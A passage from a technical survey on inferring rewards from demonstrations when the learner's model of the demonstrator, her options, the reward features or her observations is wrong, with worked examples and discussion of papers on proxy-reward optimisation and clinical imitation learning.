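Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their learner finds the reward parameters θ that make the record most probable under its model. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choices.

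They first show that, for any record of continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator whose choices are as close as desired to the model's, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. In their example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers when her reward parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The record contains a single choice, 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1.

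In fact, θ is near 0, and when θ is below 0.001, she favours a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she picks from it less than once in 3,000 choices, so her behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts. But the numbers in the interval have the highest probability density, so the record technically consists of her most likely action. Hong and colleagues reasonably doubt that anything like this happens in practice.

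They then prove a bound for better-behaved demonstrators:

average reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and predicted choices.

The divergence is an average over the states she visits, with the model using her true reward. The bound requires the logarithm of every action's probability to be strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple exception, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

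For a demonstrator whose discount factor γ* differs from the assumed γ̃, they show that the divergence is at most

2kR_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where k is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. This confirms that the divergence vanishes as the discount factors approach each other, but the numbers are not reassuring. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is 7.3. Simply predicting that all four actions are equally likely gives a divergence of at most 1.39.

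### Tests with simulated and human pilots

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound, because in all of them small errors in the model of the demonstrator came with small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, the learner had to infer the value of a goal from simulated demonstrators who either underestimated how often their moves would fail or were too short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, it had to infer the pad's position from simulated pilots. Some of them misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

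Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These pilots often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of a near-optimal pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed more of the imitated policy into that model. The reward error fell as the model became more accurate.

These results are good evidence that ordinary human mistakes need not ruin the inference, but the tests were easy in two ways. In each test, the learner had to infer only one number. In the human test, the model also improved by moving straight towards the policy that had produced the data, whereas a psychologist's improved model might fix one error and introduce another.

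### Where the disagreement comes from

Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward best fits the demonstrator's behaviour under the true model. Strong concavity also rules out two rewards with the same policy, because every action would have to be more likely under the reward midway between them than under either one, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Skalse and Abate instead allow every reward, including those that differ only by potential shaping, and their theorems about the discount factor and the dynamics rely on pairs of such rewards. They object that the uniqueness assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong concavity is typical.

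They also measure errors differently. In the two-step example, the discount factor is wrong by only 0.01. But given the true reward, the learner's model predicts that the demonstrator will almost always take L, when she does so 73% of the time. The divergence is 2.38, compared with 0.06 for a model that predicts 71% when the true share is 86%. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the model is badly wrong, so a large reward error does not contradict their bound. The learner cannot calculate this divergence without the true reward, and with the inferred cost of 909, its wrong model predicts her behaviour perfectly.

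A small error in a reward parameter can also change behaviour. A cost of 909 instead of 899 is an error of about 1%, but it reverses the choice. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward and its exact opposite can have arbitrarily close parameters if both are small. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure would help. They measure error in the parameters because they do not know where the robot will act, and some environment can always turn a small reward error into a large loss.

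Hong and colleagues' results are the better guide when the reward depends on a few unknown numbers that each visibly affect behaviour, such as the position of a landing pad. A reward that can take any value in any state does not meet their conditions, so Skalse and Abate's results apply instead. Skalse and Abate concede that restricting the possible rewards can help, but this works only if the true reward is among those that remain, and a missing reward feature would exclude it.

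### Options the demonstrator did not have

A learner can also be wrong about the options the demonstrator was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but she does not notice it. If a robot assumes she considered both packs, it concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

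The same can happen with the cup if the demonstrator cannot reach far enough to take the person-side path and so takes the laptop-side path three times. The learner starts with equal probability on weights of (2, 1) and (1, 1) and assumes that both paths were open to her. With β = 1, it gives the laptop-side path a probability of 14% under (2, 1) and 71% under (1, 1). After three runs, it assigns 99% probability to (1, 1). That probability should still be 50%, because she would have taken the laptop-side path under either set of weights.

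Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grid worlds with lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her own set of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The table shows how much more reward the robot would have earned with the right set. A negative number means the mistake happened to help.

| Who has the best option | Robot's set compared with the person's | Average loss | Largest loss |
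|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 | – |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 | – |
| Both | Partly different | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Only the robot's set | Larger | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Only the robot's set | Partly different | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one error into the other and reverses the sign of the loss. If the person picks the same path from either set, and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few, the losses cancel out on average, but real robots may make one error more often than the other.

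The average loss in the last row is about as large as the reward for reaching the goal. In the worst cases, the person chose the best of her bad options, but that path was the worst in the robot's set. In one example, both her paths were long and crossed a lot of lava, and she took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained shorter paths with less lava but not the path she had rejected, so the robot inferred that she liked long paths and lava.

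The researchers chose these sets at random. In a more realistic test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although stopping elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed she had also considered stopping elsewhere, and lost 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, to make it more likely to include the ones the person rejected. This would have helped with the lava but not with the peanuts. The shopper noticed only one pack and rejected nothing, so the robot went wrong by using a set that was too large.

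## What the learner infers when a reward feature is missing

A learner that is missing a reward feature usually cannot express the true reward, because no weighting of the features it has matches what the demonstrator wants. Having the wrong behavioural model or the wrong set of options is different, since the learner can still express the true reward even if it fails to find it. Most methods avoid the problem of missing features by assuming the feature list is complete. Arora and Doshi define a separate problem for incomplete lists, in which the learner has to find the missing features as well as the reward. Even work on misspecification can assume that the true reward is among those the learner considers, as *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) does when it studies learners that cannot represent the expert's policy.

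### Matching only the known features

Let k stand for the features the learner has and m for the ones it lacks. The true reward lost by following the learner's policy π instead of the demonstrator's is then

θ_k·(μ_k of the demonstrator − μ_k of π) + θ_m·(μ_m of the demonstrator − μ_m of π).

Apprenticeship learning and the maximum entropy methods keep the loss from the known features small, which is enough for their guarantee when the feature list is complete. They don't control the loss from a missing feature. If the learner matches the expert's expectations for the known features exactly, the remaining loss is the missing feature's weight times the gap between the expert's and learner's expectations for that feature.

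Suppose the demonstrator's reward weights are 2 for distance to the laptop and 1 for distance to the person, but the learner has only the laptop feature. Her person-side path has a laptop-distance total of 12.65 and a person-distance total of 13.56. A third route has the same laptop total but passes right beside the person, so its person total is 8. A learner that takes this route matches her exactly on the only feature it has, but earns 1 × (13.56 − 8) = 5.56 less reward under her weights.

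### How the missing weight leaks into the others

Missing features also distort the weights of the remaining features. The derivation and example below are worked out here from the maximum entropy formula, not taken from a paper.

Assume that every action has a single possible outcome and that the demonstrator follows

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ_k·φ_k(τ) + θ_m·φ_m(τ)).

The learner fits P̂(τ) ∝ exp(θ̂·φ_k(τ)) and picks the θ̂ that gives φ_k the same average as in the demonstrations. If the weights are small, e^x is close to 1 + x, and both distributions are close to uniform over the available trajectories. Let φ̄_k be the average of φ_k over those trajectories, counting each one equally. Let Σ_kk hold the covariances of the known features with each other, and Σ_km their covariances with the missing ones. Then

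demonstrator's average of φ_k ≈ φ̄_k + Σ_kk θ_k + Σ_km θ_m,

learner's average of φ_k ≈ φ̄_k + Σ_kk θ̂.

Setting the two equal gives

θ̂ ≈ θ_k + Σ_kk⁻¹ Σ_km θ_m.

The learner's estimate equals the true weights of the known features plus the missing feature's weight multiplied by Σ_kk⁻¹Σ_km. This multiplier is the slope from a regression that predicts the missing feature from the known ones.

Statisticians know this expression as omitted-variable bias. If ability raises wages and able people stay in school longer, a regression of wages on schooling alone attributes part of the effect of ability to schooling. In linear regression the formula holds for effects of any size, but here it is an approximation for small weights. The covariances here also come from the trajectories that were available rather than the ones the demonstrator chose. The bias therefore depends on the layout of the table,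 and more demonstrations on the same table will not reduce it.

### Height and closeness

In the following example, t is 1 if the cup travels high above the table and 0 if it travels low, and h is 1 if the cup passes close to the person and 0 if it stays far away. The demonstrator gives h a weight of −2 and t a weight of 0, so she prefers to keep the cup away from the person and does not care about its height. The learner has only the feature t. Both use β = 1.

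After the demonstrations, the robot moves to a new table, where it can take a high path away from the person, (t, h) = (1, 0), or a low path close to the person, (0, 1). The demonstrator would take the low path, which is worse, 12% of the time. The robot chooses each path with the probability that its learned reward implies.

| Options during the demonstrations | Learned weight of t | Worse path on the new table | Reward lost compared with the demonstrator |
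|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | −2 | 88% | 1.52 |
| All four combinations | 0 | 50% | 0.76 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | 50% | 0.76 |

In the first row, height and closeness always go together. The demonstrator takes the low path 88% of the time because that path stays away from the person, but the learner attributes her choice to height. The regression slope is 1, so all of the missing feature's weight moves to t. The learner then predicts her choices perfectly, and no amount of data from this table would reveal the mistake. On the new table, the learner takes the path she dislikes 88% of the time. Its average reward is −1.76, compared with −0.24 for the demonstrator. A robot that always picked the option with the highest learned reward would do even worse, with a regret of 2.

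When all four combinations are available, height and closeness are uncorrelated and the slope is 0. The demonstrator goes high half the time and low half the time, so the learner gives t its true weight. But it misses everything she cares about, because she seems to pick at random when judged by height alone, and the learner treats her strong preference for distant paths as noise. The learner predicts 25% for each combination, while she takes each of the two distant paths 44% of the time and each of the two close ones 6% of the time. A researcher who compared whole paths would notice the error, provided that the record includes more than height.

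In the last row, every path keeps away from the person. The demonstrator again splits evenly and the learner again gives t a weight of 0, but this time its predictions are perfect. Omitting h does no damage while h stays the same, and the loss of 0.76 appears only when h varies. Adding h to the list would not have revealed its weight. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited ideal feedback in a single environment can leave such a weight undetermined. But only a learner with h on its list could tell that the weight was undetermined.

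A test in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) fits this pattern. The researchers chose the three features that came into play least in the data and fixed their weights at 1, when the true values were 8, 3 and 8. The wrong weights made almost no difference. The researchers also note that a learner with a separate feature for every state avoids the problem in discrete environments. Such a learner can represent any reward on states, but it has no basis for guessing the reward of a state that appears in no demonstration.

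The bias can also change sign. If the demonstrator could choose only between (0, 1), a low close path, and (1, 0), a high distant one, the learner would give t a weight of +2. The same person, with the same preferences, would seem to dislike height on one table and like it on another. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two tables would give a weight of 0.

The formula happens to be exact in all of these cases, but it is only approximate for the options (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The slope there is ½, so when the missing weight is −2, the formula gives t a weight of −1, while the exact maximum entropy estimate is −0.57. When the missing weight is −0.2, the formula gives −0.1 and the exact estimate is −0.095. The formula predicts the direction of the error well, but its size less accurately.

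### A push away from the person

On a real robot arm, geometry alone can cause a movement that changes one feature to change another. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance to people. Her push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to carry things lower.

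This follows from the standard rule for learning from pushes, which changes the weight on each known feature in proportion to how much the push changed that feature. To see whether it happens with real pushes, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a cup. Each correction targeted the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They then calculated what a robot would have learned from the same pushes if it had lacked the targeted feature. The pushes had changed the remaining features by more than a negligible amount, so a robot that learned from every push would have picked up preferences nobody had expressed.

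The experiment used single pushes rather than complete demonstrations. With full demonstrations, accidental changes could average out if they went in random directions, but not if the arm's joints or the layout of the room always linked the same two features.

### Other methods have the same blind spot

Behavioural cloning can fail in the same way, even though it doesn't use reward features, because someone still has to choose its inputs. Suppose a clone trains on the options (0, 0) and (1, 1) with height as its only input. It learns to go low 88% of the time, which is perfect on this table. On the new table it still goes low 88% of the time and loses the same 1.52.

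Giving the clone both inputs only partly helps. Height and closeness are identical in the training data, so any two weights that sum to −2 fit equally well. A standard gradient fit starting from zero gives each a weight of −1. The two paths on the new table then tie, so the clone picks at random and loses 0.76.

A Bayesian learner can still become overconfident when a reward feature is missing. Suppose the true weight of t is 0, and the learner starts with equal probabilities for weights of −2, 0 and 2. After the demonstrator has gone low in nine runs out of ten, the learner gives −2 a probability of 97.5%. After 22 runs out of 25, that probability has risen to 99.97%, and the probability of the true weight has dropped to 0.03%.

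Among the weights the learner considers, −2 explains the data best. It also fits the data perfectly, so checking its predictions against this table would not reveal the error, and more data increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

The outcome is very different if the learner has both features. Suppose it considers weights for t and h of (−2, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −2), again with equal probabilities. Each pair predicts the same behaviour on this table, so the probabilities stay at one third however many runs the learner sees. On the new table, the two paths tie under its average reward. The learner cannot tell which path to take, but its probabilities represent that uncertainty, so it could ask for guidance.

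### Teaching risk

The bias formula requires the covariances between known and missing features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) instead bounds the worst-case loss in performance. The teacher's reward is w·φ(s), where the weight vector w has length 1. The learner sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A, called the learner's worldview, can drop or mix features.

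If Av = 0 for some direction v, the learner cannot see differences along v. Two policies whose feature expectations differ only in that direction look the same to it. The teaching risk measures how much the teacher cares about such differences:

ρ = the largest value of w·v among all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

ρ is the length of the part of w that the learner cannot see, so it lies between 0 and 1. If A only drops some features, ρ is the length of the missing weights divided by the length of all the weights. With weights of 2 for the laptop and 1 for the person, dropping the person gives ρ = 1/√5, or about 0.45, and dropping the laptop gives about 0.89. In the example with height and closeness, all the weight is on the missing feature, so ρ = 1.

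If the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations perfectly as far as it can see, then

loss ≤ ρ × ‖μ of the teacher − μ of the learner‖.

In the example with the third route, ρ is 0.447 and the distance is 5.56, so the bound is 2.49. Multiplying by √5 to return to the original weights gives 5.56, exactly the loss. If the match is only good to within ε, the bound becomes

loss < ε/σ + ρ × D,

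where D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The number σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a direction that is perpendicular to all the invisible ones, and it is 1 if A only drops features. When ρ = 0, this is essentially the original guarantee for feature matching. When ρ is positive, the second term remains however many demonstrations the teacher gives.

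### When the best demonstration is a bad lesson

Haug and colleagues illustrate this with five cells in a row. From left to right, the cells' rewards before rescaling are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The learner can only tell whether a cell is the middle one.

The best policy heads right and then alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step. Its mirror image heads left and alternates between the first two cells, for an average of −0.75. Both policies pass through the middle equally often, so the learner cannot distinguish them and may follow the mirror image after a teacher demonstrates the best policy.

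She can limit the damage by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. If she goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, she averages 0.25. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between the second and third cells and averages −0.25. This worst case is better than the one she risks by demonstrating the optimal policy. But this only helps a teacher who knows which features the learner can't see, and most people who show a robot how to carry a cup don't know that.

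Haug and colleagues also prove that if ρ is positive and the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary, the teacher's optimal policy is not optimal under any reward the learner can express. A learner might then notice that none of these rewards fully explains the teacher. That assumption fails in a decision process with finitely many states and actions, where the set has flat sides and corners, and a policy at a corner is optimal for a range of rewards. For example, with the options (0, 0) and (1, 1), always going low is optimal both for a demonstrator who only minds closeness and for one who only minds height.

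### Experiments with random worldviews

The researchers tested the bound on a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks, with one feature per block and random weights. They gave the learner between 1 and 100 random combinations of these features, with five trials for each number, and used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to train it to match an optimal teacher.

As teaching risk fell, the learner's true performance varied less from run to run, as the theory predicts. But performance was often high and steady even when the risk was fairly large, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative in general". A high discount factor helped, because when later rewards count almost as much as early ones, a learner can do well by finding a single good region, even a distant one.

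The bound is loose partly because D covers every difference between policies, including those the learner can see and has already matched. When the only options are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the bound is 2.83 on the scale of the original weights. But a learner that matches height on this table automatically also matches closeness, so its actual loss is zero.

The bound can also be falsely reassuring, because it covers only a learner that matches a teacher in a given environment. The loss of 1.52 arose outside that case, when a robot took the learned reward to a new table without demonstrations. Calculating ρ also requires the true weights, which the teacher knows but the learner doesn't. The researchers therefore let the teacher add the feature that reduces ρ most. Learners did significantly better with features chosen this way than with random ones, although the teacher had to know both the true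 reward and the learner's worldview.

### When omission has no limit

In the example with height and closeness, a robot can lose at most 2, because the cup cannot get any closer than "close". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when the damage has no such limit. Their model leaves out inference altogether. A person gives a robot a reward that mentions only some of the things she cares about, and the robot optimises it. They assume the following:

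- The world consists of L attributes. The person's utility U is continuous and rises with each of them.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's reward is continuous, rises with each of the attributes it mentions and ignores at least one other.
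- The robot keeps changing the world until its reward approaches the highest feasible value.

Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could get a higher reward by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes. This happens even though the reward doesn't penalize the omitted attribute.

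In one example, a system recommends content, and its designer cares about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system's reward includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so that utility, their sum, is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5, then falls to 14.14 when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulation, where every choice of two attributes eventually led to a loss.

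The example does not show an unlimited loss, because a sum of squares also rises when an attribute becomes very negative. Their main theorem proves that the loss is unlimited under two conditions. The first is that for every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, states far enough away in any direction are either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility below any given level. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete reward that a robot can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to at least u.

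For example, let a mentioned attribute x and an omitted attribute y share a budget, x + y ≤ 10, and let the utility be −e^(−x) − e^(−y). More of either is always better, but by less and less. Splitting the budget evenly gives a utility of −0.01. A robot that is rewarded only for x pushes y to its minimum:

| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| −5 | 15 | −148 |
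| −10 | 20 | −22,026 |

### Do the conditions hold?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because compactness alone does not guarantee that things will get worse. In one example, the utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below 0, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. A robot that maximises x ends with a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss if the world started at (3, 3) but a small gain if it started at (2, 2). The condition is also too strong because it rules out any utility with a lower limit, although incomplete rewards can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

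Neth instead proposes the condition that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first result, this implies that a robot that settles on a final state leaves the world worse than it was before. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but people can judge it one attribute at a time. For example, few people would accept the lowest possible well-being in exchange for more revenue, however large the gain.

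The theorem applies to an inferred reward with any weights on the mentioned attributes, as long as each weight is positive. A learner with a missing feature can violate this condition, as when it gives t a weight of −2 or +2 depending on the table. If it learns a negative weight for something the person wants more of, the robot will actively reduce that thing, and the theorem does not cover this failure.

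The assumption that all attributes compete for the same resources matters just as much. A robot arm that carries a cup low over the table gains no reward by moving closer to the person, unless the shortest low path passes by her. Without such competition, maximizing the reward does not require minimizing the omitted attribute.

### Holding things still, or changing the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies within their model, also assuming that U and C are smooth, that attributes bring diminishing returns, and that the compactness condition holds. The first remedy is to stop the robot from changing any omitted attribute. If its reward then equals the person's utility with those attributes held at their current values, every gain in reward is also a gain in utility. However, the robot has to preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

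The second remedy is to let the person switch the robot off or give it a new reward at regular intervals. On its own, this guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before she can react. In the worst case, her best move is to switch it off at once. The prospects improve if the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often she intervenes. She should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent:

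sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i).

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity for an attribute with value s_i is 1/(2s_i). Revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5 each, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer is right to reward them at first. Utility peaks when every attribute is 5 and all four sensitivities are 0.1. After that, rewarding only revenue and engagement lowers utility.

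Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the reward always includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant, the process converges to the best feasible state. Neth objects that this requires someone to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and people use incomplete rewards because they cannot do that. He suggests stopping as soon as things get worse overall, which requires less information but does not guarantee any improvement.

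### A complete list is not enough

Adding the missing attributes removes one source of failure, but the reward can still trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards with this flaw that rise with every attribute the person cares about. A powerful optimiser of such a reward reaches a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper proves that any such state, including the worst of them for the person, is the optimum of some reward that includes every attribute.

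In the recommendation example with no attribute below 0, one such state has revenue at 10 and everything else at 0. The designer's utility there is 10, compared with 14.14 under the reward that left out diversity and well-being. A reward that includes every attribute but weights them badly can therefore be worse than one that omits some. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such rewards exist and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

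*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a fixed reward for outcomes, whether written by hand or learned from data, leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless that reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Under these conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good outcomes. In the recommendation example, a system too weak to raise revenue and engagement above 5 each would give the designer the maximum utility of 20. But the system's own reward does not show that it should stop there, because that reward is 10 at this point and keeps rising to 14.14 while the designer's utility falls.

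## Observations the demonstrator had and the record lacks

When the demonstrator acts on an unrecorded observation, such as the spoken warning that made them take the cup the long way round, the log contains identical situations followed by different actions. No reward on the recorded states can make the long way the single best choice on some days and the short way on others.

A missing reward feature does not always make the demonstrator appear to act differently in identical situations. When height and closeness to the person always went together, a learner without the closeness feature still predicted the demonstrator's choices perfectly. Such inconsistency is also ambiguous evidence of a missing feature, because a noisy demonstrator produces it too.

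### Doctors who look wrong a quarter of the time

Benac and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a medical example. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose the better treatment, but the dataset does not record the readings.

Patients who look alike in the data get B 75% of the time and A 25% of the time. A one-step Boltzmann learner with β = 1 fits this with a reward difference d that satisfies e^d = 0.75/0.25, so d = ln 3, or about 1.10. Under this fit, B is better for everyone and a quarter of the decisions are errors, although none of them actually were.

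Suppose the right treatment gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. The doctors then average 1 per patient. A machine that maximises the inferred reward gives everyone B and averages 0.75. A machine that copies the recorded proportions gives A to a random quarter of patients and averages 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. More records of the same kind would not help either machine.

### The smallest change that makes the experts look optimal

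Benac and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that the experts were nearly optimal and the variation comes from information the record lacks. They do not try to recover that information. Instead, they ask how much the reward would have to change from one episode to the next, such as from one patient's stay to another's, for the recorded actions to look optimal. With z_n for the change in episode n and x for the recorded state, the problem is to

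minimise Σ_n ‖z_n‖, subject to (mismatch between the recorded actions and the optimal policy for r(z_n, x, a)) ≤ ζ.

If every z_n is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which can reduce the mismatch only to some minimum. If the limit ζ is below that minimum, some changes must be nonzero. A perfect match is always possible because z_n could encode the whole sequence of actions, so the informative result is how small the changes can be.

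That size is meaningless unless the reward has a fixed scale. Suppose z_n enters the reward as φz_n and the learner can choose φ freely. Halving every z_n and doubling φ leaves the reward the same, so the learner could make the changes look as small as it liked. Benac and colleagues prevent this by fixing how z_n enters:

r(z_n, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k exp(−‖x − μ_k‖² / 2σ²) × z_{n,k,a}.

Here r̄ is a neural-network reward that all episodes share. Each μ_k is the centre of a kernel, a bump of height 1 and width σ in the space of recorded states. A coefficient of 2 adds 2 to the reward of action a at the centre, 1.21 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 3σ. The size of z_n is the sum of its absolute coefficients, in units of reward. The penalty applies once per episode, so a hidden fact that affects ten decisions near the same centre is not penalised ten times.

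The learning has two phases:

1. Set every z_n to zero and fit the shared reward r̄, using a version of the causal-entropy method. The learner has no model of the dynamics, so it enforces the soft Bellman equations only approximately, on the recorded transitions.
2. Freeze r̄ and fit the coefficients z_n and the kernel centres, with a penalty on the size of z_n in place of the limit ζ. A further penalty keeps the Q-values for z_n = 0 close to those from the first phase. Otherwise the learner could improve the match by altering the Q-values, and the size of z_n would understate what is missing.

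In the blood-pressure example, suppose the model must give every recorded treatment a probability of at least 95%. At β = 1, this requires an advantage of at least ln 19, or 2.94, for the treatment the patient got. The first phase has already given B an advantage of 1.10, so the advantage must change by 1.85 for patients who got B and by 4.04 for those who got A. The average change across all patients is 2.40.

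Benac and colleagues use a temperature of 0.3 (β = 3.3). At that setting, every figure shrinks to 30% of its value and the average becomes 0.72, although the same information is missing. They therefore keep the temperature fixed when comparing sizes.

Freezing r̄ also affects the answer. If the shared reward gave B an advantage of 2.94 in the example, only the patients who got A would need a change, and the average at β = 1 would be 1.47 instead of 2.40. The two phases therefore compute what must be added to the best ordinary explanation. This is a reasonable quantity to want, but it is not the smallest possible change, so the two phases do not solve the original problem exactly.

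### Navigation, cancer and intensive care

The first tests used three simulated navigation tasks with 500 expert trajectories each. The learner saw only the agent's position. In one task, a hidden binary variable determined whether the agent should turn left or right at the centre of the map. The other two tasks added a second turn. This turn depended on the same hidden variable in one task and on an independent variable in the other.

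In the cancer simulator, the expert decided each month, for up to 30 months, whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The researchers hid some of the simulator's variables from the learner. The last test used hourly records, with 14 clinical variables plus time, from 1,684 real intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The clinicians chose between no treatment, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), intravenous fluid, or both.

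| Test | What the learner saw | Actions matched, ordinary method | Actions matched, with changes | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent turns | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one tissue variable | 93.73% | 97.68% | 0.54 |
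| Cancer | Two tissue variables and time | 91.72% | 97.17% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.87% | 96.26% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.22% | 89.41% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.24% | 90.66% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.79% | 90.21% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden variables matter. Elsewhere, the ordinary method already matched nearly every action.

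The size of the changes closely follows the amount of hidden information. Two linked turns require about the same change as one turn because a single hidden variable explains both. Two independent turns require more than twice as much. In intensive care, adding weakly predictive variables to the record hardly reduced the size, but adding all the recorded variables more than halved it. The changes also show where information is missing. When the learner saw only time in the cancer simulator, the ordinary method did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest changes appeared near those months.

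The match percentages are much weaker evidence. Benac and colleagues report a 90% match in intensive care, compared with 50–60% for earlier methods, but they fit each z_n to the actions of the same stay they then score. With 30 kernels and four actions, each stay has 120 coefficients but only about 60 decisions on average. The penalty keeps most coefficients small, but a high match still doesn't show that the method can predict actions it wasn't fitted to.

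The method also cannot show that the experts were nearly optimal. Suppose the doctors never checked blood pressure and gave A to a random quarter of their patients. The records would be the same as before, and so would the average change of 2.40. The result measures how much information could be missing if the experts acted nearly optimally. In the intensive-care data, the remaining 5.63 could reflect unrecorded bedside assessments or clinicians' habits or mistakes. It could also reflect a missing reward feature, such as some patients' wish to avoid a drug, because z_n changes the reward whatever the cause.

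### When copying still works

Other researchers study whether a learner can do as well as a demonstrator who had more information. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, answer this using a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Someone must supply the diagram, but it doesn't have to specify how strong the effects are.

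In one example, a drone films a driver who decides whether to accelerate by looking at the distance and speed of the car in front and at its tail light. The drone records the distances and speeds, but it cannot capture the light and does not record the reward.

To test whether the learner can imitate the demonstrator, we first delete every arrow that leaves the action in the diagram, so that any remaining link between the action and the reward comes from something else, such as a common cause. We then look for a set of variables that the learner can observe before acting and that makes the action and the reward independent in the remaining diagram. If such a set exists, the learner can copy how often the demonstrator takes each action given those variables, and it will earn the same reward on average. If not, no policy computed from the record can match her in every environment that fits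 the diagram.

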